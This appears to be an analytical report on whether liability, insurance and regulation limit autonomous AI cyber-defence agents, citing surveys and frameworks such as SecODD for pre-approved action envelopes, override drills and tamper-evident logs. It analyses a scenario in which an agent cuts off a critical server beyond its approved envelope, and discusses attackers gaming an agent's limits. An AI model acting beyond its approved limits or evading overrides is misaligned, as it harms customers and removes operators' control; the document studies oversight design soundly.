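Legal duties, lawsuits and insurance policies give operators reasons to require human approval before software acts, but that doesn't prove any operator requires it for those reasons. A water company may require approval because its agent raises too many false alarms, and would still do so if every rule disappeared.

### The claim to test

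A rule holds back delegation if, without it, an operator would have let software take an action alone. Anyone claiming this has to name the rule, the operator and the action, because changing any of them can change whether the claim is true.

In the earlier example, a cyber policy that covered attacks but not mistakes raised the confidence the software needed to disable the administrator's account from 80% to 95%. The policy therefore changes what happens only when the software's confidence is between those figures. Below 80%, the company would have asked an analyst anyway, and above 95% the software still acts on its own. The policy made almost no difference for the laptop, so a company that requires analysts to approve every laptop isolation probably has some other reason.

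At least five things other than liability, insurance and approval rules could explain limited deployment. The software may raise too many false alarms. Staff may distrust it even when it is accurate, because they can't see how it reached its answer. The equipment may be too old to accept instructions from it. The operator may lack the money to install it, or the people to run it and correct its mistakes.

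Several of these can apply at once, which makes the claim easy to get wrong. For example, an insurer might exclude mistakes by AI agents at a utility whose controllers are also too old for an agent to isolate. The manager could truthfully give the exclusion as a reason for not delegating, but the old controllers would still prevent delegation if the insurer removed it.

### How many organisations let AI act alone

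Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) gives the most direct figures, though the company sells software that responds to attacks automatically. When Darktrace asked security professionals about the "level of AI autonomy in your SOC today", 14% said AI could act independently, including taking some remediation actions, 70% said it could act only with human approval, and 13% said it could only make recommendations.

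Among chief information security officers, 18% said their AI could act independently, compared with 9% of threat analysts. Darktrace suspects that executives overestimate what their companies have deployed. The true figure may be closer to 9%, since analysts are the ones who would see the AI act without them.

The SANS Institute, a security training company, runs surveys that are less tied to one product, though vendors sponsor them. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 39% of respondents used AI for automated incident response. Yet only 7% of those using AI described their deployment as "fully autonomous", meaning that AI operates with very little oversight. That is about 5% of the whole sample, which contained only organisations that used AI or planned to. "Automated response" evidently includes much work that a person still approves.

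Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software, found that 15% of large critical infrastructure operators used automation to contain incidents in minutes, up from 10% a year earlier, and another 51% wanted to do so within a year (Help Net Security, *Even with OT network visibility, critical infrastructure operators struggle with legacy equipment*, 2026). In a British survey of critical infrastructure by the security firm Bridewell, 36% of respondents used AI to automate incident response (Computer Weekly, *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*).

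The figures are lower for the systems that run physical equipment. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) found that only 5% of respondents had agentic AI in production for OT security and 16.2% were running a pilot or proof of concept. Christopher's *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (2025), another SANS survey, found that 12% had installed or expanded playbook software for OT in the previous year, the lowest share for any specific technology listed.

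| Survey | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Over 1,500 security professionals, according to the Cloud Security Alliance | AI can act independently, including some remediation | 14% | Darktrace sells autonomous response |
| Bromiley | 536 professionals at organisations using or planning AI | "Fully autonomous" deployment, among those using AI | 7% | Backslash Security sponsored it; the author works for a vendor of AI for SOCs |
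| Help Net Security on Palo Alto Networks | Over 1,600 security and operations leaders | Contains incidents in minutes through automation | 15% | Palo Alto Networks sells automation |
| Computer Weekly on Bridewell | 600 professionals in British critical infrastructure | Uses AI to automate incident response | 36% | Bridewell sells security services |
| Christopher | 330 industrial security professionals | Installed or expanded OT playbook software in the past year | 12% | Acronis sponsored it |
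| Nozomi Networks | Industrial security professionals | Agentic AI in production for OT security | 5% | Nozomi Networks and BlastWave sell OT security |

The vendors' figures warrant caution because they could be biased in either direction. A vendor can use a low figure to advertise a problem it can solve, or a high one to suggest that customers' competitors have already bought. Survey respondents are also probably keener on the vendor's products than average. The surveys are good enough to establish that autonomous action is uncommon, but too rough to distinguish a share of 5% from one of 15%.

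The surveys are weaker still on which actions organisations delegate. Darktrace's "some remediation actions" could mean isolating a laptop or cutting off a control room, so an organisation that automates only the first could reasonably have picked either of the top two answers. The closest substitute is Bromiley's question about which decisions practitioners were confident AI could make without a person. The share was 49% for classifying threats, 37% for incident response and 30% for confirming that a threat is real. Containment depends on confirming the threat, where confidence was almost the lowest of any task.

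The figures also show little difference between sectors. The percentages for large infrastructure operators (15%) and security teams in general (14%) are similar, but they are not directly comparable because one question was about fast automation of any kind and the other was about independent AI.

### The reasons they give

Practitioners complain mostly about inaccurate software. In Bromiley's survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings in AI threat detection or response, up from 45% in 2025. They mentioned false positives, trouble recognising new threats, and confident but wrong answers. About two-thirds said an AI tool had sent their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year, and 22% said this had happened more than ten times.

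Errors on that scale could explain most approval requirements even without legal pressure. In Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026), a vendor survey, 30% of AI users said the software's verdicts matched an experienced analyst's at least 90% of the time. Another 44% said 70 to 89% of the time, and 22% said 50 to 69%. Agreement with an analyst is only a rough stand-in for accuracy, but taken at face value, these figures put many of the systems near or below the 80% needed to disable the administrator's account, and most of them well below the 98% needed to cut the OT link. With systems like these, a sensible operator would require human approval even if it faced no risk of being sued.

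Distrust of AI is about more than error rates. Darktrace found that 74% of respondents were limiting AI's autonomy until its explanations improved, although 89% said they already had good visibility into its reasoning. At least 63% must therefore have given both answers. Either respondents take "explainability" to mean more than seeing the reasoning, or they chose the most respectable reason offered. Darktrace had an interest in asking about explainability because it uses it to market its software.

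The *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) found a similar pattern in satisfaction. Security teams were happiest with endpoint detection and tools for containing attackers, and least happy with AI tools. Endpoint software also isolates laptops. Teams seem willing to rely on containment when the tool is mature, which suggests that they object less to the action than to the AI choosing it.

Old equipment and limited budgets are the main obstacles in OT. Among the operators Palo Alto Networks surveyed, 52% said legacy OT made it hard to see what was on their networks, and 74% had not integrated their IT and OT security operations. Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026) reports that 43% of the 696 industrial practitioners in a SANS survey cited budget as the main barrier to expanding their OT detection platforms. Vendors commenting on the British government's Cyber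 Shield plan described similar obstacles in Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* (2026), where an engineer at the security firm Illumio named legacy infrastructure, slow patching, cost and uneven experience with AI.

The SANS industrial survey also points to a reason for caution that doesn't depend on the law. Only 15% of practitioners said their critical processes could run safely by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know whether they could. A plant that can't run by hand has nothing to fall back on if a defensive system wrongly disconnects its equipment. Palo Alto Networks puts the mean cost of downtime for infrastructure operators at $288,563 an hour. At that rate, a wrongful containment that stopped such a plant for a day would cost nearly $7 million.

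Staff shortages both limit deployment and encourage it. In a SANS survey on AI in industrial systems, a lack of AI skills or resources and doubts about trust were the biggest limits on using AI for defence, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption* (2026). The survey's sponsor had a stake in the subject; SANS Institute's *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026) shows a marketing director from the security vendor OPSWAT presenting the results alongside their author. But Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that 33% of industrial organisations were deploying AI or automation to make up for possible staff losses. A plant with no staff on duty overnight has a stronger reason to let software act, but no one there to notice its mistakes.

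Law and regulation rank low on the one list of barriers that includes them. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey that asked 69 security leaders for the single biggest barrier to making full use of their SOC. Poor visibility across the organisation came first with 24%, followed by a lack of automation and a lack of skilled staff. "Regulatory or legal requirements" came at or near the bottom.

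That is weak evidence against the claim. The question was about the SOC as a whole, so a leader whose lawyers had forbidden automatic account lockouts might still have named visibility. Respondents could give only one answer, so any second reasons were not recorded. With 69 respondents, the least common answers differ by one or two people.

Legal worry may also be behind other survey answers. A security chief who wants better explanations of AI outputs may want them for a judge or a regulator. However, 88% of Darktrace's respondents were confident that they could explain AI outputs to business decision-makers and regulators. In Bromiley's survey, 43% said internal risk management was the main driver of AI governance, while 24% said regulation. This fits the earlier observation that many approval rules are company policy, but the survey didn't measure how many of those policies were written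 out of concern about lawsuits.

The surveys described here do not test the claim, because none of them asked organisations whether they would have automated a particular action if a particular rule had not existed.

### Regulated and unregulated sites

Comparing organisations that face rules with those that don't is a better test than asking organisations for their reasons. In the 2025 SANS industrial survey, 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory cyber security rules. Christopher found that regulated facilities were ahead in every category of technology, both installed and planned, and 72% of respondents said compliance had led to investment in logging, monitoring and detection. In the Bridewell survey, regulation was the main driver of security spending for 35% of organisations, up from 26% the year before.

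Rules seem to increase spending on detecting attacks. Playbook software for OT ranked last in investment at both regulated and unregulated sites, but regulated sites were ahead in that category too. If regulation were holding back automatic response, they should have been behind.

About 191 respondents had regulated sites and 139 did not, and only 12% of the whole sample had invested in playbook software. With groups this small, the margin of error on the difference in investment between them is about seven percentage points, so a lead smaller than that for regulated sites could be chance.

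A second problem is that governments regulate the largest and most critical facilities, which also have bigger budgets and more staff. Those resources may explain why regulated sites lead in technology, and that lead could hide a slowing effect of the rules.

Christopher reports that regulated sites suffered about half as many financial losses and safety impacts from incidents as unregulated ones. This is the survey's most striking finding in favour of regulation, but it rests on very few cases. Only 22% of respondents, roughly 73, had an incident. Of those incidents, 13% (about nine) involved financial loss or compromised data, and 8% (about six) involved a risk to safety. If two or three of these cases had happened at regulated sites instead of unregulated ones, the difference would disappear.

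### Cases in which a rule changed what operators did

The best evidence would be a case in which an operator switched off automatic containment because a lawyer, insurer or regulator objected. Companies have little reason to publish such a decision. The cases below are similar to that one in some respects.

The strongest evidence that lawyers and insurers slow incident response concerns human responders, not software. Woods, Böhme, Wolff and Schwarcz interviewed 69 incident response experts for *Lessons Lost* (2023) and found that cyber insurers often appoint lawyers to direct the technical investigators. These lawyers add contractual and communication steps that slow the work. They also often advise investigators not to write down remediation steps or produce a formal report, because the other side in a lawsuit might obtain these documents. An AI agent that logs every decision would create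 the kind of record these lawyers try to avoid. The study has no comparison group, and the delays it describes mostly begin after the outside team arrives, long after the first computer needs to be isolated.

A 2016 hospital case shows a limit on automatic security software that started as a technical precaution. Hourly antivirus scans on a computer that displayed heart-monitoring data cut off the display during a procedure, and staff took about five minutes to restart it while the patient lay sedated. The manufacturer, Merge Healthcare, told the FDA that the customer had not followed its instructions on which files the antivirus should leave alone. A hospital that now exempts such a machine from automatic action is following a supplier's condition, and would be in a weak legal position if it ignored that condition, but the condition exists because the scans did cause harm.

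The electricity grid offers an example of operators redesigning systems around a rule. Under NERC's standards, control systems that could affect 1,500 megawatts or more at a single power plant carry a medium-impact rating and extra duties. Owners of large plants can split their shared systems so that none reaches the threshold, and NERC has published advice on how to do so. The split also improves security, since an intruder in one part can't reach the rest. A defence agent with authority over every unit might rejoin the parts, at least for the purposes of the rule. An owner could therefore have a compliance reason to refuse a single agent for the whole plant, or to install several separate ones.

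Some organisations keep a person in charge without citing any rule. Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026) reports that HelpAG, a security company in the United Arab Emirates, launched more than 20 AI agents in its security operations centre in six months. Other agents supervise them, but a human keeps final accountability. HelpAG's chief executive presented such limits as ordinary good practice.

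Rules have also sped up deployment. In October 2021 the White House budget office ordered federal civilian agencies to install endpoint detection and response software, which can isolate a machine immediately. The order put the tool for automatic containment on a very large number of government computers, but it didn't tell agencies to let the software act alone. DORA goes a little further for European banks by naming automated isolation as a technique they may use.

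In OT, the December 2025 principles call for a human in the loop for most active AI control of physical equipment. In the SANS survey that Help Net Security covered, 26% of the AI systems used in industrial operations could write data or commands back to control systems, and 26% of respondents weren't sure whether theirs could. Some of the systems that can do this may still wait for an operator's approval. But an organisation that doesn't know whether its AI can change a control system is unlikely to be following the advice closely, so the advice probably isn't what limits its deployment of AI.

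### What comparison studies of other technologies found

Economists have measured how legal rules change the adoption of other technologies. None of these studies involves cyber defence, so they are analogies. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule affects with the change over the same period in an unaffected group.

*Privacy Protection and Technology Diffusion* (2009), by Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, compared American hospitals with and without state laws restricting the release of patients' information. States passed these laws at different times, and some passed none. The laws reduced hospitals' adoption of electronic medical records by more than 24%, apparently because records are worth more when hospitals can exchange them, and the laws made exchange harder.

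The result shows that a rule written for one purpose can greatly reduce adoption of a technology it doesn't mention. The 24% figure doesn't carry over to autonomous cyber defence, because that effect depended on the technology becoming more useful as neighbours adopted it. A containment agent's usefulness to a utility depends little on whether its neighbours have one.

*Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* (2014), a later study by the same pair, bears more directly on liability. After some states made it easier to use electronic records as evidence in court, hospitals there were about a third less likely to adopt electronic medical records, presumably because digital records help people who sue. A containment agent leaves a much fuller record than an analyst's memory of a phone call. The finding may not carry over fully, though, because those hospitals were choosing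 between paper and computers, whereas a SOC already logs nearly everything.

Payments can increase adoption despite such fears. In 2009 Congress offered payments to hospitals that adopted electronic records, but excluded some, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Adler-Milstein and Jha, 2017) compared the two groups. The yearly increase in adoption rose from 3.2 to 14.2 percentage points among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the rest. The payments therefore added about eight points a year. If cost stops a small water utility from automating, a subsidy would probably do more than a change in liability law.

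In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability can reduce innovation by driving suppliers away. A maker of faulty jaw implants went bankrupt around 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer. DuPont won almost all the cases, but other large suppliers saw the cost of defending them and stopped selling to implant makers. New patents for implants fell by roughly a third compared with patents for other medical devices.

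In cyber defence, the equivalent supplier is the company that provides the language model inside a vendor's agent. If a blackout led to lawsuits against model developers, they might forbid use of their models in control rooms, and every utility using the product would lose it at once. The comparison is imperfect because implants brought the polymer suppliers a tiny part of their revenue, so leaving that market cost them little, while infrastructure could be a valuable market for AI companies. The study also counted patents, which measure invention, not whether security teams switch on a feature.

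*Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), by the same two economists, found the opposite effect. When states limited what patients could recover from doctors, medical device patents fell by about 14%. Doctors who faced less liability apparently had less reason to want devices that reduced mistakes. Liability therefore discourages technology that creates new legal risk and encourages technology that reduces existing risk. A containment agent does both, since it adds wrongful containments and removes late ones, so predicting liability's effect on deployment from these studies requires knowing which of those mistakes courts punish more.

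### Whether insurers change their clients' security

Research on cyber insurers depends mostly on documents and interviews. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, Romanosky and colleagues (2019) read policies filed with American state regulators. They found that insurers asked applicants many questions about security, but some charged a flat rate and others priced mainly by a company's size and industry. A premium that doesn't depend on security gives the client no reason to improve it. In *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a report for the British think tank RUSI, MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan (2021) concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers hoped.

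Both studies predate much of the period when insurers tightened their terms and began to require multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection. Those requirements probably spread both tools, since a company that can't get cover without a tool has a strong reason to buy it. But their effect is hard to separate from that of the wave of ransomware that frightened insurers and their clients at the same time.

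Car insurance offers a cleaner test of what an insurer can do when it measures behaviour directly. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied an American insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let a device record their driving. Drivers became about 30% safer while the device was recording. A cyber insurer could in principle monitor an agent's false alarms in the same way and set premiums accordingly. At present it mostly relies on a form that the client fills in once a year. Bromiley found that only 17% of practitioners formally track their AI's false-positive rate, so most clients usually couldn't give an insurer that number.

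### A study that could test the claim

A direct test of the effect on deployment needs records of what software was allowed to do, because opinions about the reasons can't establish the effect. Security vendors have these records, since their systems store whether an analyst must approve each type of action for each customer and when that setting changed.

In December 2027, the same software may become high-risk under the AI Act at designated utilities but not at others, so researchers could compare the two groups before and after that date. They should also compare different agent actions within each company, because the Act might affect the use of an agent that can cut the link to operational technology but would hardly affect one that isolates office laptops. High costs or general distrust would discourage the use of both.

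To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose 6% of utilities in each group let software cut the link in 2027. By 2029 the share has fallen to 4% among designated utilities and risen to 9% among the others, while the share that automates laptop isolation has risen from 30% to 45% in both groups. The designated group would have been expected to gain three percentage points, as the others did, but it lost two, so the estimated effect of the rule is minus five points. Because laptop automation rose equally in both groups, the difference is unlikely to be due to designated utilities having less money or less trust in AI.

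If 14% of operators not subject to the rule delegate an action, the study would need about 300 operators in each group to detect a fall to 7%, and about 630 to detect a fall to 9%. A small country won't have designated that many utilities, so researchers would have to pool data from several countries.

Operators could also distort the comparison by reacting early. Systems already in service will mostly be exempt from the new duties, so some utilities may rush to install agents in autumn 2027, which would make the rule seem to have increased delegation. Governments also designate the most important utilities, which were probably more cautious to begin with. Comparing utilities just above and just below a size threshold would help, provided operators hadn't restructured to stay under it, as power plant owners can under NERC's standards.

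Insurance renewals offer a quicker test. American insurers have been adding generative AI exclusions at renewal, and renewal dates are spread over the year for reasons that have little to do with security. An operator that renewed in January could have lost cover months before a similar operator that renewed in October. If the exclusions affect deployment, the first operator should change its settings earlier. Because the exclusions apply even when a person approves the action, the expected change is a switch from language-model agents to fixed playbooks, with no increase in human approval.

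## Approving limited automatic actions in advance

Pre-authorisation is advance approval for a defined class of actions under stated conditions. Suppose that in March the electricity company's chief information officer signs a document that lets the defence agent disable an office account for up to an hour whenever it estimates at least a 90% probability that someone has stolen the password. When the agent disables an account in November, a named person has already approved actions of that kind, though not that particular one.

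Someone who approves each action as it comes up can look at the evidence for it. A chief information officer who approves automatic lockouts in March can't know whether an alert in November will be false, but has time to ask the backup team what a lockout would break and to test one on a quiet Sunday. An analyst with ten seconds to decide doesn't have time for either.

Open-ended delegation would mean giving the agent broad access and a goal, such as keeping attackers out, and letting it decide which actions are acceptable. A fixed playbook is the narrowest form of pre-authorisation, because a person has chosen both the actions and their order. An agent with a list of permitted actions has more discretion, but only within the list.

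Pre-authorisation helps mainly by preventing the agent from making expensive mistakes, not by making it more accurate. The break-even for disabling the administrator's account was 0.80 because a wrongful lockout cost $2 million, mostly because of what depended on the account. If the company excludes every account that runs a backup or that repair staff use, a mistake on the remaining accounts might cost $200,000 on average. With the same $0.4 million cost of delay and the same reviewer, the break-even would then fall to 0.16/(0.4 + 0.16), or about 0.29.

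### Which approval rules it can satisfy

Advance approval easily meets NIS2's requirement that management approve a company's security measures. Where Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a list of permitted actions isn't enough unless someone is also there to stop the system. The NCSC's interim advice of 20 August on AI agents similarly recommends named responsibility, real-time monitoring and the ability to halt an agent immediately, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

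Advance approval doesn't work where a rule applies to each action individually. Where American rules require a licensed nuclear operator's consent to an action, an operator who has never heard of that action can hardly have given it. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, approving a policy in advance doesn't count as human involvement in a later decision to lock out a particular customer. The lockout is still solely automated, so if it seriously affects the customer, the company needs one of the article's exceptions.

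It is less clear whether the Five Eyes advice on high-impact actions allows approval in advance. Most readers would take it to mean that each action needs approval, but operators decide which actions need approval, and a company could argue that a lockout with a time limit and a tested reversal no longer has a high impact. Contracts are easier to adapt. If a security firm needs a customer's permission before it disables an account, they can write a standing permission into the contract.

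### How SecODD defines the limits

*SecODD*, which researchers in South Korea published in October 2026, sets out in detail how a company could write such permissions down. It adapts an idea from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself. The equivalent for a defence agent is an envelope with four dimensions:

ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

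In the formula, A stands for types of asset, T for periods of time, D for levels of data sensitivity and P for permitted responses. The company approves the combinations of these that the agent may use. With five types of asset, three kinds of period, three levels of data sensitivity and six responses, there are 270 possible combinations. For example, the company could allow the agent to isolate an office laptop on a normal afternoon but not during a planned software rollout.

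The paper's worked example is a company's SOC:

| Dimension | The agent may act alone | The agent may not act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Computers that don't run live services, test identities | Access roles on live systems, services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation, agreed quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, software releases |
| Data | Public, internal, low sensitivity | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
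| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation |

The range of pre-approved actions can also expand under conditions set in advance. For example, the agent might temporarily have permission to isolate a live server that is normally off limits if there is a severe ransomware indicator and recent proof that the agent's own software is intact.

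Inside the envelope, the agent is always in one of four control states:

- **Advisory:** the agent proposes and a person decides.
- **Reversible automated:** the agent acts alone, but only where staff can undo the action within a set time.
- **High-impact automated:** the agent takes serious actions that someone has approved in advance, and a person must review each one afterwards.
- **Halt:** the agent stops and keeps only minimal authority.

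Alarms, human overrides and failed checks on software updates move the agent from one state to another. At the electricity company, isolating a laptop would belong in the reversible state. Disabling the administrator's account would probably be a high-impact action, since the paper gives revoking credentials as an example of one.

### Measuring whether a person could step in

*SecODD* also calls for an estimate of the probability that a qualified person could override the agent within a set time, given the agent's control state at that moment. The company bases the estimate on records of how fast staff acknowledge alerts, whether the override channels work and who was on call. With this estimate, an auditor can check a promise of oversight that would otherwise be vague.

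Suppose the company runs 40 unannounced drills at night and the analyst stops the agent in time in 34 of them. The estimated success rate is 85%, with a margin of error of roughly ten points either way because there were only 40 drills. If the daytime rate is 98%, the company has a reason to give the agent more authority by day than by night, even though it most needs the agent's help at night.

This probability differs from q, the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches. An analyst who is awake, trained and ready to override the agent may still fail to notice that the lockout is wrong. In the earlier experiment, reviewers with a conventional prompt stopped 45% of bad actions. If the two figures are independent, the chance that someone stops a wrongful lockout in time is about 0.85 × 0.45, or 38%, so a company that reported only the 85% would look much safer than it was.

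### Seven conditions for due care

The framework ends with seven conditions that together serve as evidence of due care. The right-hand column applies them to the invented electricity company.

| Condition | What it involves | At the electricity company |
|---|---|---|
| Declared envelope | A numbered version of the envelope and a list of forbidden actions | The document signed in March |
| People in place | Advance approval of high-impact actions, and review within a set time | An analyst on shift who checks every account lockout |
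| Independent evaluation | Mock attacks and a trial in shadow mode, where the agent records what it would do without doing it | A month's shadow trial on office systems |
| Tamper-evident logs | Inputs, model versions, confidence scores, commands and overrides | Logs on a server the agent can't alter |
| Prompt updates | Safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline | A dated record of each update |
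| Working override | Several ways to stop the agent, and regular rehearsals | Drills by console and by telephone |
| Incident reports | Reports after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days | Much the same timetable as NIS2 |

The conditions on updates and evaluation can conflict. If the vendor's deadline is 14 days and the utility needs six weeks to test a new model, the utility must either install an update it hasn't finished testing or miss the deadline. After the CrowdStrike outage, a careful operator might well prefer to miss the deadline.

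The paper calls the seven conditions a "Mitigation Safe Harbor", but states that they confer no legal immunity. They would help a company show a court or regulator what it had done. The paper also proposes an accountability score, which rises if an action was outside the envelope, if nobody was likely to be able to intervene, or if one of the seven conditions failed. The score is meant to organise the inquiry after an incident, not to calculate damages.

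### A migration mistaken for ransomware

The paper tests the framework on the migration case mentioned earlier. An agent in the reversible state detects mass file-renaming on a critical application server. It cuts the server off from the network, ends its sessions and freezes its service principal (the identity that software uses to log in to other services), so customers lose the service.

The audit first establishes the control state, then compares the action with the envelope, reviews the evidence for each party, checks the seven conditions and proposes remedies. The action fails the envelope check because the envelope did not allow for the migration. It passes the other checks because the logs are complete, overrides are fast enough and the rollback works. Most of the responsibility falls on the company, and some on the supplier for not testing how its detection drifted.

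The agent reverts to giving advice when it lacks information about planned changes, and it needs two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. If false alarms recur on the same kind of critical system, it loses its authority to act alone on those systems.

The scenario seems to misclassify the response by the paper's own definitions. The paper's example of a high-impact action is freezing a service principal on a critical system, yet the audit classes the whole response as reversible. High-impact actions on identities need approval from two people, and nobody approved this one, so the human oversight check should probably have failed too. If specialists can misclassify an action in a simple example, a utility's staff will sometimes do so in more complicated cases.

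The agent also probably could not have detected that it was outside its envelope. A rule that restricts it to giving advice when change information is missing works only if it can detect the gap, and an empty change calendar looks the same whether nothing is planned or somebody forgot to fill it in.

Requiring two signs reduces false alarms, but the agent also catches fewer attacks without human approval. If each sign appears in 1% of harmless cases and 90% of real attacks, and the two are independent, both appear in only one harmless case in 10,000 and in 81% of attacks. Two signs based on file activity would not be independent, because a migration renames and rewrites files at the same time. Mass renaming plus an alert for a stolen password would be a better pair.

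The passes and failures come from applying the framework to an invented case, and no SOC has used it in the field. The paper recommends calibrating the thresholds and weights with data from real SOCs. The scenario is decent evidence that the framework prompts useful questions after an incident, but it can't show that the framework would make wrongful containment rarer.

### Who should set the limits

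In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues proposed four principles in their paper for Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, and they also start from an envelope:

1. Policy rules limit what the agent does. The operator lists the permitted actions and the equipment that automation must never alter except under emergency authority, such as protection relays. It also sets time limits and a safe state for the agent to fall back to.
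2. The agent hands over to a person when it passes a threshold for elapsed time, uncertainty, risk or effect on outsiders.
3. Third parties can audit each decision from protected logs.
4. Operators agree in advance how to warn neighbours, including those across a border, whom an automatic action may affect.

The thresholds might have prevented the wrongful cut at the electricity company. The paper's sample list of permitted actions includes isolating part of a network, so the list alone might not have stopped the agent. But the session belonged to an outside supplier, and one of the triggers for asking a person is an effect on an outside organisation. *SecODD*'s four dimensions do not cover neighbours or suppliers, while the Balsillie paper has no measure of whether anyone would be available when the agent asked.

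Before using the time limits, an operator would have to decide, for each action, what happens when the time runs out. If the agent isolates a laptop at 2 a.m. with a one-hour limit and nobody renews it, reconnecting the laptop at 3 a.m. might let the attacker back in. For the OT link, an automatic reconnection might be what the control room needs.

Both frameworks leave most of the writing to the operator. In *Fighting AI with AI*, Baldoni (2026), a former head of Italy's national cyber security agency, proposes a larger role for governments. They would define thresholds in advance and pre-authorise companies to take narrow, reversible measures on systems the companies control, such as revoking access, isolating resources and putting a system in safe mode. Public authorities would take the lead if containment required more than that.

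The proposal would help an operator more after an automatic action than before it, since a utility doesn't need a government's permission to isolate its own laptop. An operator that stayed within a government's published limits would have good evidence of reasonable care, whereas now it can point only to its own policy. Those limits could also settle doubts where a regulator's rules seem to require a person's consent. But "reversible" would need a definite meaning in each sector, and a list that covered both banks and hospitals would probably be too short to help the banks.

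Britain's Cyber Shield is a plan to both build and regulate autonomous cyber defence agents. Pairs of agents would defend systems and probe them for weaknesses, working "under the control and authority of their owners", according to Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input*. Computer Weekly reports that owners, government bodies or regulators could set the agents' limits, and that some agents might run national operations on the UK's behalf.

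National automatic blocking could conflict with owners' control of their own networks. One planned function of the Cyber Shield is to block known malicious domains and networks automatically across the country, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense*. If a hospital's laboratory supplier were put on the list by mistake, every participating hospital that used the supplier could lose contact with it at once. An action that is low-risk on one network may not be low-risk on all of them, so owner control would have to include the right to refuse a national block.

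The plan is at an early stage. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* says that no system can yet fix vulnerabilities fully autonomously and that the July plan had no timeline. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, had spoken of a working capability within five years.

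Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the 2026 Budget gave the first phase £60 million and announced early work on a "regulatory deployment sandbox" to help companies deploy new technology. If the sandbox records how often agents isolate the wrong thing, it could supply the field data that *SecODD* lacks. A security executive quoted in the article pointed out that nobody yet knows how far the tools will act without human oversight.

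### The boundary of a company's own systems

All of these proposals for advance approval cover only systems that the company controls. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (12 August 2026) sets up a programme that lets vetted American companies go further and enter or disrupt the systems of foreign criminal groups, but only under government control and with written approval for each operation. It leaves companies free to continue other lawful defensive operations.

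The electricity company can therefore let its agent block an attacker's address at the company's own firewall. However, no internal document could authorise the agent to break into the attacker's server to delete the stolen customer database. The agent also should not act on the contractor's infected computers unless the contractor has agreed to this.

### When the envelope goes out of date

An envelope of pre-approved actions is based on the network as it was on the day of approval. Suppose a company has 2,000 machines and 2% of them change role each month. After a year without a review, about 430 will have changed role at least once. Most of those changes won't matter, but one of the machines may be an office computer that now runs the control room's licence server.

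The usual answer is to make approval expire. The NCSC's August advice tells organisations to regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy is still proportionate, and *SecODD* suspends an agent's authority when a rollback rehearsal fails. Linking the approved actions to the company's inventory would catch changes sooner, if the inventory is accurate. Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* quotes Josephine Wolff, who teaches cyber security policy at Tufts University, calling inventories "really important and really hard".

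During planned maintenance, it would be better for an envelope to exclude only the machines that staff are working on than to switch off automatic containment everywhere. Companies tend to schedule maintenance for nights and weekends, when ransomware groups also often attack. Switching off containment everywhere would leave the whole company waiting for a person to respond at those hours.

### When attackers learn the envelope

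Attackers who know the limits can stay where the agent may not act. If it can isolate ordinary laptops but can't change access roles on live systems, those roles become the best place to hide. Attackers could also enter a false migration in the change calendar or set off false alarms. *SecODD* acknowledges that the logs and safeguards are themselves targets, yet it requires vendors to disclose the declared envelope when they make claims about their products. Regulators and insurers need that information, but publishing it in full would help attackers.

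The operator can keep the exact thresholds private, protect the calendar as carefully as the agent, and alert a person immediately when something suspicious happens where the agent can't act. It can also cap the number of machines the agent may isolate, which limits the damage if an attacker tricks the agent. With a cap of 20 an hour, an attacker who provokes false alarms can take only 20 machines offline each hour. But if real ransomware reaches 200 machines in the first hour, the agent will isolate 20 and a person will have to approve isolating the other 180. The cap needs to be lower for servers than for laptops.

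### Safe harbours and who pays

Some proposals go beyond evidence of care and would change liability itself. At the Harvard discussion, Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official who is now a partner at an investment firm, suggested a safe harbour for software makers. They would be liable for a bad outcome only if they had not taken basic precautions, such as using the latest known secure version of an open-source package. Knake was talking about software flaws, but a similar rule might protect an operator from claims over a wrongful containment if it had tested the agent, kept logs and stayed inside its envelope.

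James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that such a scheme may be hard to put into practice, because AI changes the threats and the rules would have to define the liabilities and the technology that counts as compliance. Another risk is that operators will meet the listed requirements and stop using their judgment. The migration audit shows how this could happen: the company met the requirements for logs, override speed and rollback while its customers had no service. A court can look beyond the list and ask whether a reasonable operator would have checked the calendar, but a statutory safe harbour might prevent that.

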